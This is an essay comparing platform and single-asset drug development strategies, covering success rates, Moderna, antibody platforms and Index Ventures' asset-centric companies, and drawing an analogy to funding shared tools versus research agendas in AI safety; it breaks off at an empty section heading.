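# Platform and single-asset strategies in biotech, and the choice between shared tools and research agendas in AI safety

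## The two kinds of drug company and the matching choice in AI safety

Companies that develop new medicines mostly follow one of two strategies. Some invest in a single asset, the industry's term for a drug candidate and the rights and data attached to it. Others build a platform, a technology or capability that they expect to reuse to make many candidates. The choice affects how a company raises money and how much it has left if its first drug fails.

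Organizations in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, face a choice that looks much the same. They can build tools that many researchers use, such as testing software, or pursue one line of research that they believe will work. Drug development is the older field and far better measured, with published success rates going back more than a decade.

### From a drug target to an approved drug

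A new medicine usually starts with a drug target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that plays a part in a disease and that a drug could act on with a measurable effect. Researchers then look for a molecule that acts on the target. They may screen thousands of small molecules, or billions if a computer does the first pass, or they may turn to biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies that patients usually take by injection. *Drug discovery and development* (2023), an introduction for patients and the general public, puts this early work at five or six years. Two or three years of preclinical work follow, in which researchers test the best molecules in cells and animals and check for toxicity in at least two species. A molecule that passes these tests is called a drug candidate, which means only that it is fit for testing in people.

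In the United States the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to let trials begin or put them on hold. Trials run in three phases, and the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives their usual sizes. In Phase I, doctors give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how much the body tolerates. In Phase II they give it to up to several hundred patients for up to two years, looking for signs that it works and for further side effects. Phase III takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years, typically compares the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment, and is the most expensive step. If the results are good, the company asks the regulator for permission to sell the drug. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives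 the time from first human dose to approval as eight to ten years. People in the industry call the arrival of a trial's results a readout.

Most candidates fail somewhere along this path. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) used records from the data company Citeline on 10,954 development programs between 2014 and 2023. Of the programs in Phase I, 47.3% advanced, compared with 28.0% in Phase II and 55.0% in Phase III. Regulators approved 91.8% of the applications that followed. Multiplying the four rates gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. Earlier editions of the analysis found a chance of 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021.

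Part of that decline is deliberate. The Phase I success rate fell from above 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% by 2021–23, and Chancellor attributes much of the drop to companies enrolling patients earlier and looking for signs of benefit straight away, so that they can abandon weak drugs before the large trials. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain the whole decline, because Phase III rates fell too, and a drug that fails in Phase III has already used up most of the money. The decline may since have stopped. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide rates were unchanged from the year before. Among small companies, programs that used AI passed Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three years, well ahead of comparable programs, but the group is small and its Phase II rate was only level with its peers'.

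The 6.7% figure depends on the counting method. Citeline counts every pairing of a drug with a disease, while Schuhmacher and colleagues counted active ingredients and checked whether each won a first approval for any disease. If a company tries one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one of them, Citeline's method records one success in five and the other method records one in one. Schuhmacher and colleagues found an average success rate of 14.3% for 18 large firms between 2006 and 2022. Those firms also differ from the small companies that make up much of the industry, so the gap between 6.7% and 14.3% is weak evidence of who is better at making drugs.

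Average success rates combine diseases with very different odds. In Citeline's data, the chance of approval from Phase I ranges from 4.5% for respiratory disease to 19.1% for blood disorders. A company can also be valuable despite a low success rate. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 large firms, at 8.1%, but it owned Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug with sales of nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023.

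### Assets, and what counts as a platform

An asset is one molecule, together with its patents and any trial data. A program is the work of taking one candidate drug toward approval, and a company's lead program is its most advanced. A patent typically lasts 20 years from filing, so a slow program leaves its owner less time to sell the drug without competition.

"Platform" is a looser term. *The Problem with Platform Companies* (Harding, 2026) sorts platforms by what the company reuses. Alex Harding runs a biotech startup that has not yet announced what it does, and admits it is a platform company.

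Alnylam has a modality platform, which supplies the type of drug itself. Its medicines are small interfering RNAs, short strands of genetic material that silence a chosen gene. The core technology is part of every drug the company makes, so what its chemists learn from one can carry over to the next.

Vertex had a discovery platform, which finds or designs candidates of an existing drug type. It developed an assay, a laboratory test, to show whether cells were making a particular chloride channel and moving it to the right place. Faults in that channel cause cystic fibrosis. The assay is not part of the final pill, but it let Vertex screen large numbers of compounds and keep the ones that helped.

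Disc Medicine reuses expertise in one area of disease, non-cancerous blood disorders, and is not built around a single technology. It claims that people who know these disorders very well will see uses for molecules that others have missed.

Steven Holtzman, a veteran biotech executive, had earlier made a similar main distinction. Malone's *On biotech platform strategy* recounts that Holtzman separated companies built on a new type of medicine, such as Genentech with recombinant DNA, from companies whose platform yields insights about disease, such as Millennium with genomics. He then divided the insight companies by breadth. Millennium's methods applied to almost any disease, while Agios concentrated on the metabolism of cancer cells. A company with a narrower focus has fewer chances of a successful drug and has to behave more like a company with a single product.

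Real companies lie on a "fluid continuum" between the two models, according to LifeSciVC's *Biotech Risk Cycles* (2024) by Bruce Booth, whose venture firm, Atlas Venture, backs both. He adds that even a successful platform company is eventually valued on its late-stage drugs. Companies also move along the continuum to suit the market. After the genomics bubble of 1999–2001, when funding was scarce, investors wanted drugs that were already in trials. SGX Pharma, which had a platform for discovering drugs from small molecular fragments, bought the rights to another firm's leukemia drug so that it could present itself as a late-stage company. The deal helped it secure its next financing and a stock market listing, though the drug later failed. A label like "platform company" therefore reflects both a company's technology and what investors wanted to buy that year. Harding prefers "pipeline company",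 arguing that many platforms disappoint once the technology becomes the purpose and the drugs an afterthought.

### Research agendas and shared tools

Much AI safety research concerns alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition of alignment as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still cannot say what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so most current research defines alignment more narrowly as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

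A research agenda is a line of safety research based on a particular idea of how to understand AI systems or make them safe. A trained AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a well-known agenda, try to work out what computations those numbers carry out. They hope to look inside a model and detect, for example, an intention to deceive before it deceives anyone. The agenda depends on people being able to read such things out of a model reliably enough to act on them. If they can't, much of the work loses its value for safety, even if it is good science.

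A shared tool is software, data, models or computing that many safety researchers use, whatever organization they work for. One example is Inspect, free software from the UK government's AI Security Institute for building and running evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Inspect stays useful as long as researchers need to run the kind of tests it supports, even if interpretability or any other single agenda fails.

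The division is rough in AI safety too. An interpretability group that releases its code for others to build on is both pursuing a research agenda and making a shared tool, much as a platform company with a lead program is developing both its platform and a particular drug.

### The proposed correspondence

The comparison between the fields pairs them off as follows.

| Drug development | AI safety | What the pairing rests on |
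|---|---|---|
| Platform | Shared tool | A large early cost, which many later uses are supposed to repay |
| Asset | Research agenda | Most of the value hangs on one idea being right |
| Clinical readout | Research result | News that ought to decide whether the work continues |
| Investor | Funder | An outsider who has to commit money before the evidence is in |

This analogy needs testing row by row. The shared features in the right-hand column are real but quite general. A railway also has a large early cost and many later uses, but nobody would use railways as a guide to running a safety organization. The comparison would be useful if the reasons drug platforms and assets succeed or fail also applied to safety research. There are two immediate reasons to doubt that they do.

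One difference is that builders give most safety tools away. A drug company keeps control of its platform and earns money from it, either by developing its own drugs or by charging larger companies for access and for a share of the results. A shared tool is mainly for other people's projects, which makes it look more like Illumina's products than Alnylam's technology. Illumina sells DNA-sequencing equipment to laboratories and develops no drugs. According to Malone, Holtzman would call it an equipment company, not a platform company. If shared tools are closer to free laboratory equipment, what the industry has learned about platforms may apply to them only in part. Demand for a free tool is also harder to measure. Illumina can see from its sales how much laboratories want its machines. The funder of a free tool can count downloads, but because downloading is free, the count is much weaker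 evidence of whether the work would have suffered without the tool.

The other doubt is that safety research has no equivalent of an approved drug. Before a company can apply to sell a medicine in the United States, the FDA expects adequate data from two large, controlled trials, and it then decides whether to approve the drug. Nobody makes a comparable decision about a safety agenda, and it isn't clear what that decision would be about. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that people who use the word "alignment" often disagree about what they are trying to align. On one conception, an aligned system reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so aligning it means making it better at those tasks. Someone who worries about what a very capable system might do on its own initiative would not accept that as success.

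The available tests are also weaker. Evaluations before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the world, according to the CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international review of the evidence. Drug trials can mislead too, so regulators require companies to keep monitoring a medicine after approval, but that monitoring follows a decision that everyone recognizes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further, arguing that no one can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended uses and that safety therefore requires continual adaptation, which, if right, means that a research agenda is never complete.

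Chancellor could calculate the 6.7% figure because drug approvals are dated events that anyone can count. AI safety has no agreed event of that kind, so nobody can work out what share of research agendas succeed, and funders have no base rate to start from.

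## How a drug platform is meant to pay for itself

Drug development has base rates of success, and a platform company expects to beat them. Its founders spend heavily on the technology before they have anything to test in patients. They then take one program into trials. That program has to treat a disease and also show that the technology works in people. If it does, later candidates should cost less or succeed more often, because the company has already solved the hardest technical problems. Along the way, larger drug companies pay for access to the technology, so the founders can sell fewer shares to raise money.

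### The arithmetic of reuse

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a platform that saves $10 million of laboratory work on each new candidate. It needs ten candidates to get its money back. If each has a 6.7% chance of approval, Citeline's figure for drugs entering Phase I, and each succeeds or fails independently, the ten have only an even chance of producing at least one approved drug. Candidates that share a technology can fail together, which makes the odds worse.

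If the platform instead raised each candidate's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one approval would rise to 65%. Better odds also matter more than cheaper laboratory work because trials account for most of a drug's cost. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of more than $1.4 billion in direct costs for a single approved drug, with most development spending going to trials. A platform that produces candidates quickly without improving their odds saves money on laboratory work but sends more drugs into expensive trials.

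It is unclear whether platforms improve a drug's odds of success. *A Quantitative Look at Biotech Platforms*, from Compound, an investment firm that backs such companies, concludes that any improvement is slight at best. It mentions a small review in which new types of drug sometimes succeeded more often than small molecules, and it says that genetic evidence for a target doubles the odds of success in trials. But much of that evidence is now public, so it gives no single company much of an advantage.

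### What carries over from one mRNA product to the next

Moderna, the American company behind one of the main COVID-19 vaccines, has taken reuse further than almost anyone. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-building machinery. An mRNA medicine gives the patient's cells instructions to make a chosen protein. In a vaccine, the protein usually comes from a virus, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

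Much of the physical product can stay the same when the instructions change. Moderna's chemists alter one of the mRNA's building blocks so that the body is less likely to attack the mRNA before cells can read it, and the same alteration works whatever the mRNA encodes. The mRNA travels in lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat that protect it and help it into the cell. An enzyme copies the mRNA from a DNA template, so a factory can switch products largely by switching templates, whereas makers of conventional flu vaccines mostly grow virus in eggs. A company profile on the investor site Earnings Whispers lists much the same shared assets for Moderna: patents on mRNA and on lipid nanoparticles, and one plant that can supply both trials and commercial sales.

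A company can reuse less of its delivery method when a new drug has to reach a different part of the body. A vaccine is injected into the arm once or twice, but Moderna's treatment for propionic acidemia, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot break down certain parts of proteins and fats, has to reach the liver repeatedly for years.

Neither the choice of protein nor the biology of the disease carries over from one drug to the next. Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm babies in the womb, used much the same technology as its COVID vaccine, which worked. But the cytomegalovirus vaccine didn't prevent infection well enough in its main trial, according to Webull's *Moderna (MRNA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

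Each product also needs its own trials. Moderna had years of experience with COVID vaccines, but it still had to test its flu vaccine in a late-stage trial of more than 40,000 adults aged 50 and over. The shot was 26.6% more effective than a standard vaccine, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026). The FDA at first declined to review the application and agreed to do so only after Moderna promised a further study, according to ABC News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026). For people aged 65 and over, the approval still depends on more data.

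Moderna (2026) described its late-stage pipeline on July 31, just before the flu approval and the melanoma results. The summary below includes both and shows the company's position late in the year.

| Product or program | What the mRNA encodes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Spikevax and mNEXSPIKE (COVID-19) | A coronavirus protein | On sale |
| mRESVIA (RSV, a respiratory virus) | An RSV protein | On sale |
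| mFLUSIVA (seasonal flu) | Flu proteins | Approved in the US in August 2026 |
| mCOMBRIAX (flu and COVID-19 together) | Proteins from both viruses | Authorized in the EU; not resubmitted in the US as of July |
| Intismeran (cancer) | Up to 34 markers from the patient's own tumor | Successful Phase III trial in melanoma |
| Norovirus vaccine | Norovirus proteins | Missed the bar for early success; trial continues |
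| Propionic acidemia treatment | An enzyme that patients lack | Pivotal study had enough patients by July |
| Cytomegalovirus vaccine | Cytomegalovirus proteins | Failed |

Intismeran, which Moderna is developing with Merck, is an extreme case of reuse. The companies sequence each patient's tumor and write a new mRNA for that person, but the chemistry and manufacturing process stay the same. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, reports on a trial of 1,137 people whose melanoma had been surgically removed. Adding intismeran to Merck's drug Keytruda cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42%. After two years, 82.2% of the patients who received both were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of those on Keytruda alone.

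Moderna's shares nevertheless fell 21%. Investors had hoped for something closer to the 49% reduction in an earlier, smaller trial, and analysts at BMO Capital Markets warned against assuming that the result would extend to other tumors. That assumption matters a great deal to a platform because the two companies are running nine mid- and late-stage trials of intismeran across several kinds of cancer, and the melanoma result shows that the method can work in one of them.

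The platform has not yet paid for itself without COVID vaccines. Moderna took in $534 million in the first half of 2026 and spent $1.3 billion on research and development. It also lost $23 million in the second quarter on unused manufacturing capacity, because a shared plant costs money even when there are too few products to fill it. In November, Moderna (2026) reported third-quarter net income of $0.2 billion on revenue of $1.3 billion, but the company had still lost about $2 billion over the first nine months of the year, nearly half of it because of a legal settlement. According to Reuters, Moderna is counting on the flu vaccines to replace some of its lost COVID sales, but analysts expect little revenue from mFLUSIVA before the second half of 2027.

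Moderna also had unusual luck with timing. Compound's *Modality Biotech Platform* estimates that a new type of drug takes about 14 years from the founding of the first company to the first approval, and about seven more to reach $1 billion in annual sales. For mRNA, the first approval took 20 years, but because of the pandemic, annual sales reached $1 billion less than a year later.

### What the FDA lets a company reuse

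How much work a platform saves depends partly on the regulator. In December 2022 Congress created the platform technology designation, which the FDA can give to a technology that several drugs share. The technology must already be part of an approved drug or have been used to make one. The company must also present preliminary evidence that other drugs can use the technology without harm to their quality, manufacturing or safety, and that using it is reasonably likely to make development and review significantly more efficient.

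With the designation, a company applying for its next drug can rely on relevant data from an earlier drug. These data can include manufacturing records, studies of how long the product keeps, and animal safety tests of the parts the drugs share. The company needs permission to use another company's data. The FDA may also give advice earlier and more often.

The company still has to meet the same standard for approval by showing that the new drug is safe and works. A maker of mRNA vaccines might reuse evidence about the stability of its lipid particles, but it could not reuse a COVID trial to show that a norovirus vaccine prevents norovirus. The savings are mostly in laboratory and manufacturing work, so the largest cost, the late-stage trial, stays about the same. The designation also can't help with a company's first drug, because the technology qualifies only after an approval.

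The FDA can revoke the designation. In June 2025 it granted one for the virus shell that Sarepta Therapeutics uses to carry genes into muscle, then revoked it the following month after patients who had received Sarepta's gene therapies died of liver failure.

### Selling discoveries or keeping the drugs

A company with a working platform has to decide whether to develop drugs itself or find them for others. Antibody platforms are useful to compare because their products are similar. Antibodies are proteins that bind to a specific target, and each platform finds ones that bind to a target the drug developer has chosen. Adimab searches very large collections of human antibodies displayed on yeast cells. AbCellera screens individual immune cells from animals or from people who have recovered from an infection. Regeneron uses mice in which it has replaced some of the antibody genes with human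 ones, so the mice make antibodies suitable for people.

Adimab sells drug discovery to partners, who pay fees at the start, more if a drug reaches agreed milestones, and usually a small share of sales. The partners also pay for the trials, so Adimab can take part in many programs without risking much on any of them. However, most of the profit from a successful drug goes to the partner.

Regeneron kept a large stake in the drugs that came from its mice. One of them, Dupixent, treats eczema and asthma and became one of the best-selling drugs in the world. The French company Sanofi funded much of the antibody research and development, and the two companies share the profits. Companies that keep a stake in their drugs often give up half the profits to a partner that helped fund the work.

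AbCellera has tried both finding drugs for partners and developing its own. It found a COVID-19 antibody for Eli Lilly and earned large royalties, which all but stopped when new variants of the virus escaped the antibody. It has since begun trials of its own antibodies.

That move is common. Malone reports Holtzman's view that only Ionis and Genmab had built large businesses by working for partners, and Ionis later began developing its own drugs. Alnylam, which works with closely related technology, started developing its own much earlier and became the more valuable company. Working for partners is difficult partly because a supplier with a small share of each drug needs many successes, and few technologies apply widely enough to produce them. Companies whose platforms produce data about disease also find that drug makers would rather not depend on an outside supplier, and the price of such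 data tends to fall. These comparisons favor keeping the drugs, but they leave out the companies that kept theirs and went out of business when the trials failed.

Partnerships still matter to companies that plan to keep their drugs, because they bring in non-dilutive funding, which is money raised without selling shares. A company with only one drug has good reason to hold on to it, but a platform company can give up its first drug on poor terms if it expects to make more. Holtzman recommends a sequence in which early partners get all the rights and pay milestones and royalties. As evidence builds that the technology works, the company asks for a share of costs and profits, and later for the right to sell some products itself. Millennium, the genomics company, raised only $8.35 million from venture capitalists, signed several very large partnerships and eventually sold itself for $9 billion.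 But it was offering a historic advance that drug companies badly wanted at the time.

Ordinary deals bring in much less than their announcements suggest. According to Compound, a startup that has shown a drug working in animals gets an average of $5 million to $10 million upfront and is promised another $200 million to $250 million in "biobucks", payments that depend on later success. After nine years, companies that license out a drug before human trials have typically received less than 20% of the announced total. The share is 5–7% for new or unspecified targets, compared with 20–40% for targets that other firms are already testing in people. At 5–7%, an average deal would bring in roughly $10 million to $18 million over nine years. Partners may therefore cover the smallest share of costs for the platform companies with the most original science.

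Prices may be moving in the platforms' favor. Malone's analysis of more than 2,000 partnerships from 2009 to 2023 found that average deal values rose, even after adjusting for inflation. The data are noisy, according to the article, and they record what partners promised. If most of that money never arrives, the rise is weak evidence that platform companies have more to spend.

### Do companies count what one drug teaches the next?

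The case for a platform assumes that the people running it value what they learn from each program, including the ones that fail. As an example of what a failure can teach, Frankel and colleagues cite an experimental DNA vaccine for HIV that proved ineffective in a large trial, which stopped in 2013. Scientists suspected that the DNA was breaking down before it reached the cell's nucleus. This suggested using mRNA, which only has to get inside the cell, and protecting it better on the way there. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccines do both.

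Frankel and colleagues measured such effects across the industry by comparing the chemical structures of drug candidates. They defined a drug's successors as later candidates that resemble it but nothing before it, and added up what those successors earned. Most of this revenue came from successors of drugs that had failed. Novel drugs, those unlike anything before them, were less likely to reach the market than incremental ones but led to more revenue from successors.

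They then used a two-period model to ask whether firms take this into account. A firm considering an incremental drug gets an early signal of its chances and can drop it if the signal is bad. A novel drug gives no such signal, but developing it reveals something about related drugs in the next period, whether or not it works. Firms that valued this information would accept novel drugs with lower expected sales. More novel drugs would then enter trials, and those that won approval would earn less on average.

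In the data, however, firms were substantially less willing to take novel candidates into human trials than other candidates for the same disease in the same year. The novel drugs that won approval also earned more, which suggests that firms set a higher bar for them. Firms were more willing to develop novel drugs where competitors were less active, where a drug tends to lead to many others, and where the firm put more weight on distant profits.

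Frankel and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible. A novel drug might earn more because it has no close rivals. Chemical resemblance is also a rough measure of learning, and it would miss most of what the makers of one mRNA vaccine learn from the previous one. Still, the pattern fits the history of the cholesterol drugs called statins. Because of side effects, the Japanese firm Sankyo abandoned the first statin it tested in animals. Merck built on the idea and won the first approval in 1987.

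A platform is partly a way to keep such lessons inside one company. Moderna, for example, is waiting for its results in propionic acidemia before deciding on a pivotal trial for methylmalonic acidemia, a related metabolic disorder. A charity that funds AI safety research has less reason to worry about who benefits, since it gains even when another organization uses the lesson. So it can support exploratory work that a drug company in a crowded field would turn down, as long as it counts what the work would teach when it decides what to fund.

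### When the later programs never come

Many platform companies never develop a second good drug. According to Harding, they often spend more than $50 million and three to four years, sometimes much longer, to reach a first drug candidate. Getting it into trials can bring the total to $100 million. By then the company has a valuation above $200 million, which makes sense only if more drugs are coming, and its investors are tired of paying for laboratory work. If the second and third programs are less attractive than the first, as sometimes happens, the company struggles to raise more money because its valuation assumed several good drugs.

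Harding writes from experience and doesn't count how often this happens. Compound does give figures, which it warns readers to treat as illustrative. Its staff used GPT Pro, an AI model, to compile records on about 90 to 100 of the most successful platform companies ever to list on a stock market. Half of them eventually had a drug approved, a quarter had more than one, and 15% had three or more. On average, revenue took 17 years after listing to cover research and development.

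The sample contains only successful firms, and good results are easier to find online than bad ones, so the share of all platform companies with a second approved drug is probably lower. Some of the younger firms may yet win more approvals, which would raise the share. But if only about a quarter of the industry's successful firms have a second approved drug, Harding is probably right that a steady supply of approved drugs is rare.

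His own remedy is to fund platform work only when he can see the drug it should lead to. At his startup, an investment in the technology should produce a drug candidate within about a year. Booth had proposed something similar in LifeSciVC's *Virtues of Differing Biotech Worldviews* (2012). He wanted companies to know from the start roughly how they would get to a product, and hoped for a return on $25 million to $50 million of investors' money.

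Booth also advised companies to choose their targets early and keep revisiting the choice. A company should drop its lead program if it can't find an outstanding use for it, because a mediocre lead uses up money that a better one will need. In its first three to five years, it should aim to raise at least as much from partners as from shareholders, while checking that each deal leaves cash for other work and doesn't take up all of the managers' time. It should also contract out what it can, since more than a few dozen staff is a lot for a discovery-stage company. Even then, he thought, the company usually wouldn't be worth much to investors until it had exciting data on its lead drug.

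Holtzman, by contrast, argues that the main danger for companies built on a new type of drug is spending too little early on, because their value comes from being first and staying ahead. Compound quotes this argument approvingly but opposes raising hundreds of millions of dollars to build a general technology before choosing a disease. The two positions are compatible if the early money goes toward a particular drug, but sometimes the technology isn't ready to make one. The first company to work on RNA interference was founded in 2002, and the first drug based on it was approved in 2018. Harding's one-year rule suits a company whose basic technology already works, but a company that had applied it strictly to RNA interference in 2002 might well have given up.

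## How single-asset companies work, and whether they stop in time

A single-asset company raises enough money to test one drug candidate, and if the candidate fails, the company closes or finds another. The best-known version is the "asset-centric" approach of Index Ventures, a European venture capital firm that spun off its life sciences team as Medicxi in 2016. Its partners argue that single-asset companies give up on bad drugs sooner and so save a lot of money. An economic model of how managers behave predicts the opposite. Data on cancer drugs from the 1990s fit that prediction, although they don't test Medicxi's method directly.

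### One drug, a few staff and an early sale

In the Clarivate interview *The evolution of the asset-centric approach in biotech venture capital*, Medicxi co-founder Francesco De Rubertis describes how the idea arose. One of his first investments was in Genmab, a Danish company with several antibody drugs. The first ones failed, but Genmab had so much cash that it succeeded anyway. Few European startups could count on having that much, because Europe had only a handful of biotech investors and they could not pay for a drug's entire development. De Rubertis began looking for a cheaper model in 2003 and made his first asset-centric investment in 2005.

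De Rubertis's partner David Grainger compares the drugs in a company's pipeline to gold and silver medals. A gold medal is a drug its developers strongly believe in, while a silver medal is a reasonable idea that convinces them less. Both cost the same to develop, but the gold medals bring in most of the return, and it is hard to tell the two apart at the start. De Rubertis decided to fund only companies that committed to one molecule, and to treat the founders' willingness to stake their careers on it as a sign of quality. People who would accept a drug as the fourth or fifth in a pipeline might well refuse to start a company around it.

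When a lead drug failed, the company turned to its second or third program, which often did not stand up to scrutiny. On DrugBaron, Grainger's blog, De Rubertis recalls developing "things we would never have chosen to invest in" as lead drugs. DrugBaron argues that venture investors are already insured against failure because they own shares in many companies, and that adding backups inside each company mainly makes its managers less strict. Grainger's rule is that a team should drop its drug once the chance of success falls below that of a new, untested one. The investor then gives the team another drug, chosen from everything on offer rather than from the company's own backups. The rule depends heavily on that last step, because a team that expects no second drug has a strong reason to keep working on the first.

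Booth's firm, Atlas Venture, was building similar companies by 2012, when he described the usual plan on LifeSciVC. The company takes a drug that is nearly ready for human trials and develops it until there is first evidence that it works in patients, most often from a small, early Phase II trial. The company is almost always "virtual", meaning that it has a few staff and no laboratories, and contracts out its experiments and trials. Booth aimed to spend $15 million to $25 million on each company.

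Harding estimates that a platform company can spend $100 million getting its first drug into trials. The same money would pay for four to six of Booth's companies. At Citeline's success rates, there is about an even chance that at least one of five unrelated drugs gets through both Phase I and Phase II. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to single-asset companies, because trial costs have risen since 2012 and Booth's budget usually covered only the early part of Phase II.

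Such a small company is fragile. Its staff need long experience because nobody has time to learn on the job, and one bad contractor can end the program. Booth also warns that looking for a buyer can occupy three of a company's five people. Some companies avoid the search by agreeing on a buyer at the start, as Arteaus did with Eli Lilly for a migraine drug.

The investors release money in small amounts, so the company never holds much that it could spend on a failing drug. This matters, according to DrugBaron, because managers can nearly always find a biological excuse for a bad result, such as the wrong dose or the wrong patients, and managers who have employees and a lease are inclined to accept it. Grainger calls this tendency progression bias. Medicxi responded by changing its test for continuing. The partners used to ask whether anything had killed the drug yet, and later asked whether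 they were still excited enough to put in more money, so they now stop after an ambiguous result instead of carrying on. But the new test is a poor safeguard if the partners have themselves become too attached to the drug.

Index planned to sell its drugs to large companies around Phase II, because those companies have the money and experience for big trials. Two likely buyers, GlaxoSmithKline and Johnson & Johnson, began investing in its biotech funds in 2012, according to Reuters' *Guess What This Early Skype Investor Is Betting on Now* (2016). De Rubertis says he wanted their scientists on his advisory board more than their money, because they could tell him when a drug made scientific sense but had no market. The plan works only for drugs that can show an effect early. Hirschler (2015) points out in *Venture capitalists ride biotech wave one drug at a time* that this seems to rule out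 diseases such as Alzheimer's, which need much longer trials.

### XO1

XO1 shows how small such a company can be. In 2008, doctors at a Cambridge hospital found that a patient with a head injury had bleeding inside the skull and blood that clotted as poorly as in severe hemophilia, according to Cambridge Enterprise, the University of Cambridge's commercial arm. The doctors feared the patient would die, but the bleeding stopped normally. The patient's body was making an antibody that blocked thrombin, a key clotting enzyme, without causing the bleeding that usually comes with blood thinners. Researchers engineered a synthetic version, ichorcumab.

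Index and the researchers set up XO1 in 2013 with $11 million, nearly all of it from Index. The company had two employees and contracted out everything from accounting to making the drug. Johnson & Johnson's Janssen division bought it in March 2015 for an undisclosed price. Index Ventures' *Janssen Pharmaceuticals acquires 100% of XO1* presents the sale as further validation of the asset-centric model.

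The sale shows that two employees and a group of contractors can quickly make a drug attractive to a large company. It is weaker evidence that such a company can pick good drugs or stop work on bad ones. No patient had yet received ichorcumab in a trial, so XO1 never had to respond to a disappointing clinical result. The buyer had also invested in the fund that financed XO1 and already knew the drug well.

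XO1 was one of 34 asset-centric companies that Index had created since 2005, and Hirschler calls it the eleventh to be sold. Index's own list of eleven "transactions" includes three stock market listings, so fewer than eleven were outright sales. Index held its single-drug companies for about four and a half years on average, roughly half the industry norm. Neither account gives the number of companies Index had closed, or how much each had spent before it closed. Those figures would show better than the list of sales whether Index stopped early.

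### Holding companies

A standalone single-asset company has to raise its own money and hire its own specialists. Some newer companies own many single-asset subsidiaries and have a central team that raises money, chooses the drugs and lends out experts. The team can also handle administration and purchasing. McKinsey's *A new portfolio model for biotech* names Roivant and BridgeBio as the pioneers of this model. Each subsidiary has its own managers, whose pay depends on their one drug. If the drug fails, they may be able to move to another subsidiary, which makes it easier for them to admit the failure. But McKinsey warns that a parent company with plenty of cash can fund a program for longer than it should.

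Booth was skeptical of an older type of company that collected drugs without a technology to connect them. He argued that such a company's value rose or fell with its lead drug, so money spent on the others had little effect on that value. Holding companies partly avoid this problem because they can sell one subsidiary or list it on the stock market and keep the rest.

Roivant and BridgeBio have both brought drugs to market. In August 2026 the FDA approved brepocitinib, from Roivant's subsidiary Priovant, for dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles. After a year, 55% of patients on the drug had improved at least moderately while taking little or no steroid medication, compared with 30% on placebo, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA approves Roivant's LISRAYA (brepocitinib) for dermatomyositis; now available in U.S.* (2026). In October Priovant reported good results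 for the same drug in a form of uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, according to Jensen's *Roivant, continuing ascent, claims another victory for rare disease drug* (2026). Because both results are for one molecule, the second is weak evidence of Roivant's ability to pick several good drugs.

BridgeBio won approval for a heart drug, acoramidis, in the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain. It reported $362.4 million in product revenue for 2025 and was preparing to launch three more drugs, using what it had learned from selling acoramidis. The drugs can share a sales operation even though they are based on different technologies.

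Centessa tried to apply Medicxi's model on a larger scale. Medicxi launched it in 2021 by merging ten of its companies, which had 15 programs between them, and raising $250 million from investors, according to Cambridge Enterprise's *New Pharmaceutical R&D Model*. The ten subsidiaries kept considerable independence. Centessa went public the same year and raised another $330 million.

Centessa soon had to stop several programs. In June 2022 it dropped lixivaptan, its only drug in Phase III, barely three months after dosing began, because a patient had gone to hospital with raised liver enzymes, a sign of possible liver damage. Two months later it dropped a second drug, ZF874, after another report of raised enzymes, according to Fierce Biotech's *Elevated liver enzymes force Centessa to drop a 2nd asset*. The ZF874 trial had produced its first such report the previous November.

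Centessa stopped developing its hemophilia drug, SerpinPC, in November 2024. An interim analysis had found the drug safe and well tolerated, but making it competitive would have taken more time and money, and a rival from Pfizer had just won approval. ApcinteX (2025), the Centessa subsidiary that owned SerpinPC, told European regulators that further development was "not commercially viable". Centessa moved about $200 million to its orexin program, which aimed to treat narcolepsy by acting on a brain receptor that helps keep people awake. An independent ApcinteX could not have moved the money to a better drug. Its managers would have had to close the company, find a new drug or argue for continuing.

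Eli Lilly bought Centessa in June 2026 for about $6.3 billion, plus up to $1.5 billion if the drugs reach agreed milestones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly to Buy Sleep Drug Maker Centessa in $7.8 Billion Deal* (2026). By then Centessa described itself almost entirely by its orexin program. Orexia, one of the original ten companies, had the same focus. The result supports Booth's view that one drug determines the value. It also supports the case for several drugs, since the ones that looked most advanced in 2021 were not the ones Lilly wanted.

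Centessa was hard to distinguish from the pipeline companies that De Rubertis had set out to avoid. It also gave up the tight limits on money. He told S&P Global Market Intelligence that the larger version needed practically unlimited cash so that every drug with good data could move ahead at once.

### The stopping rule and the manager's private benefit

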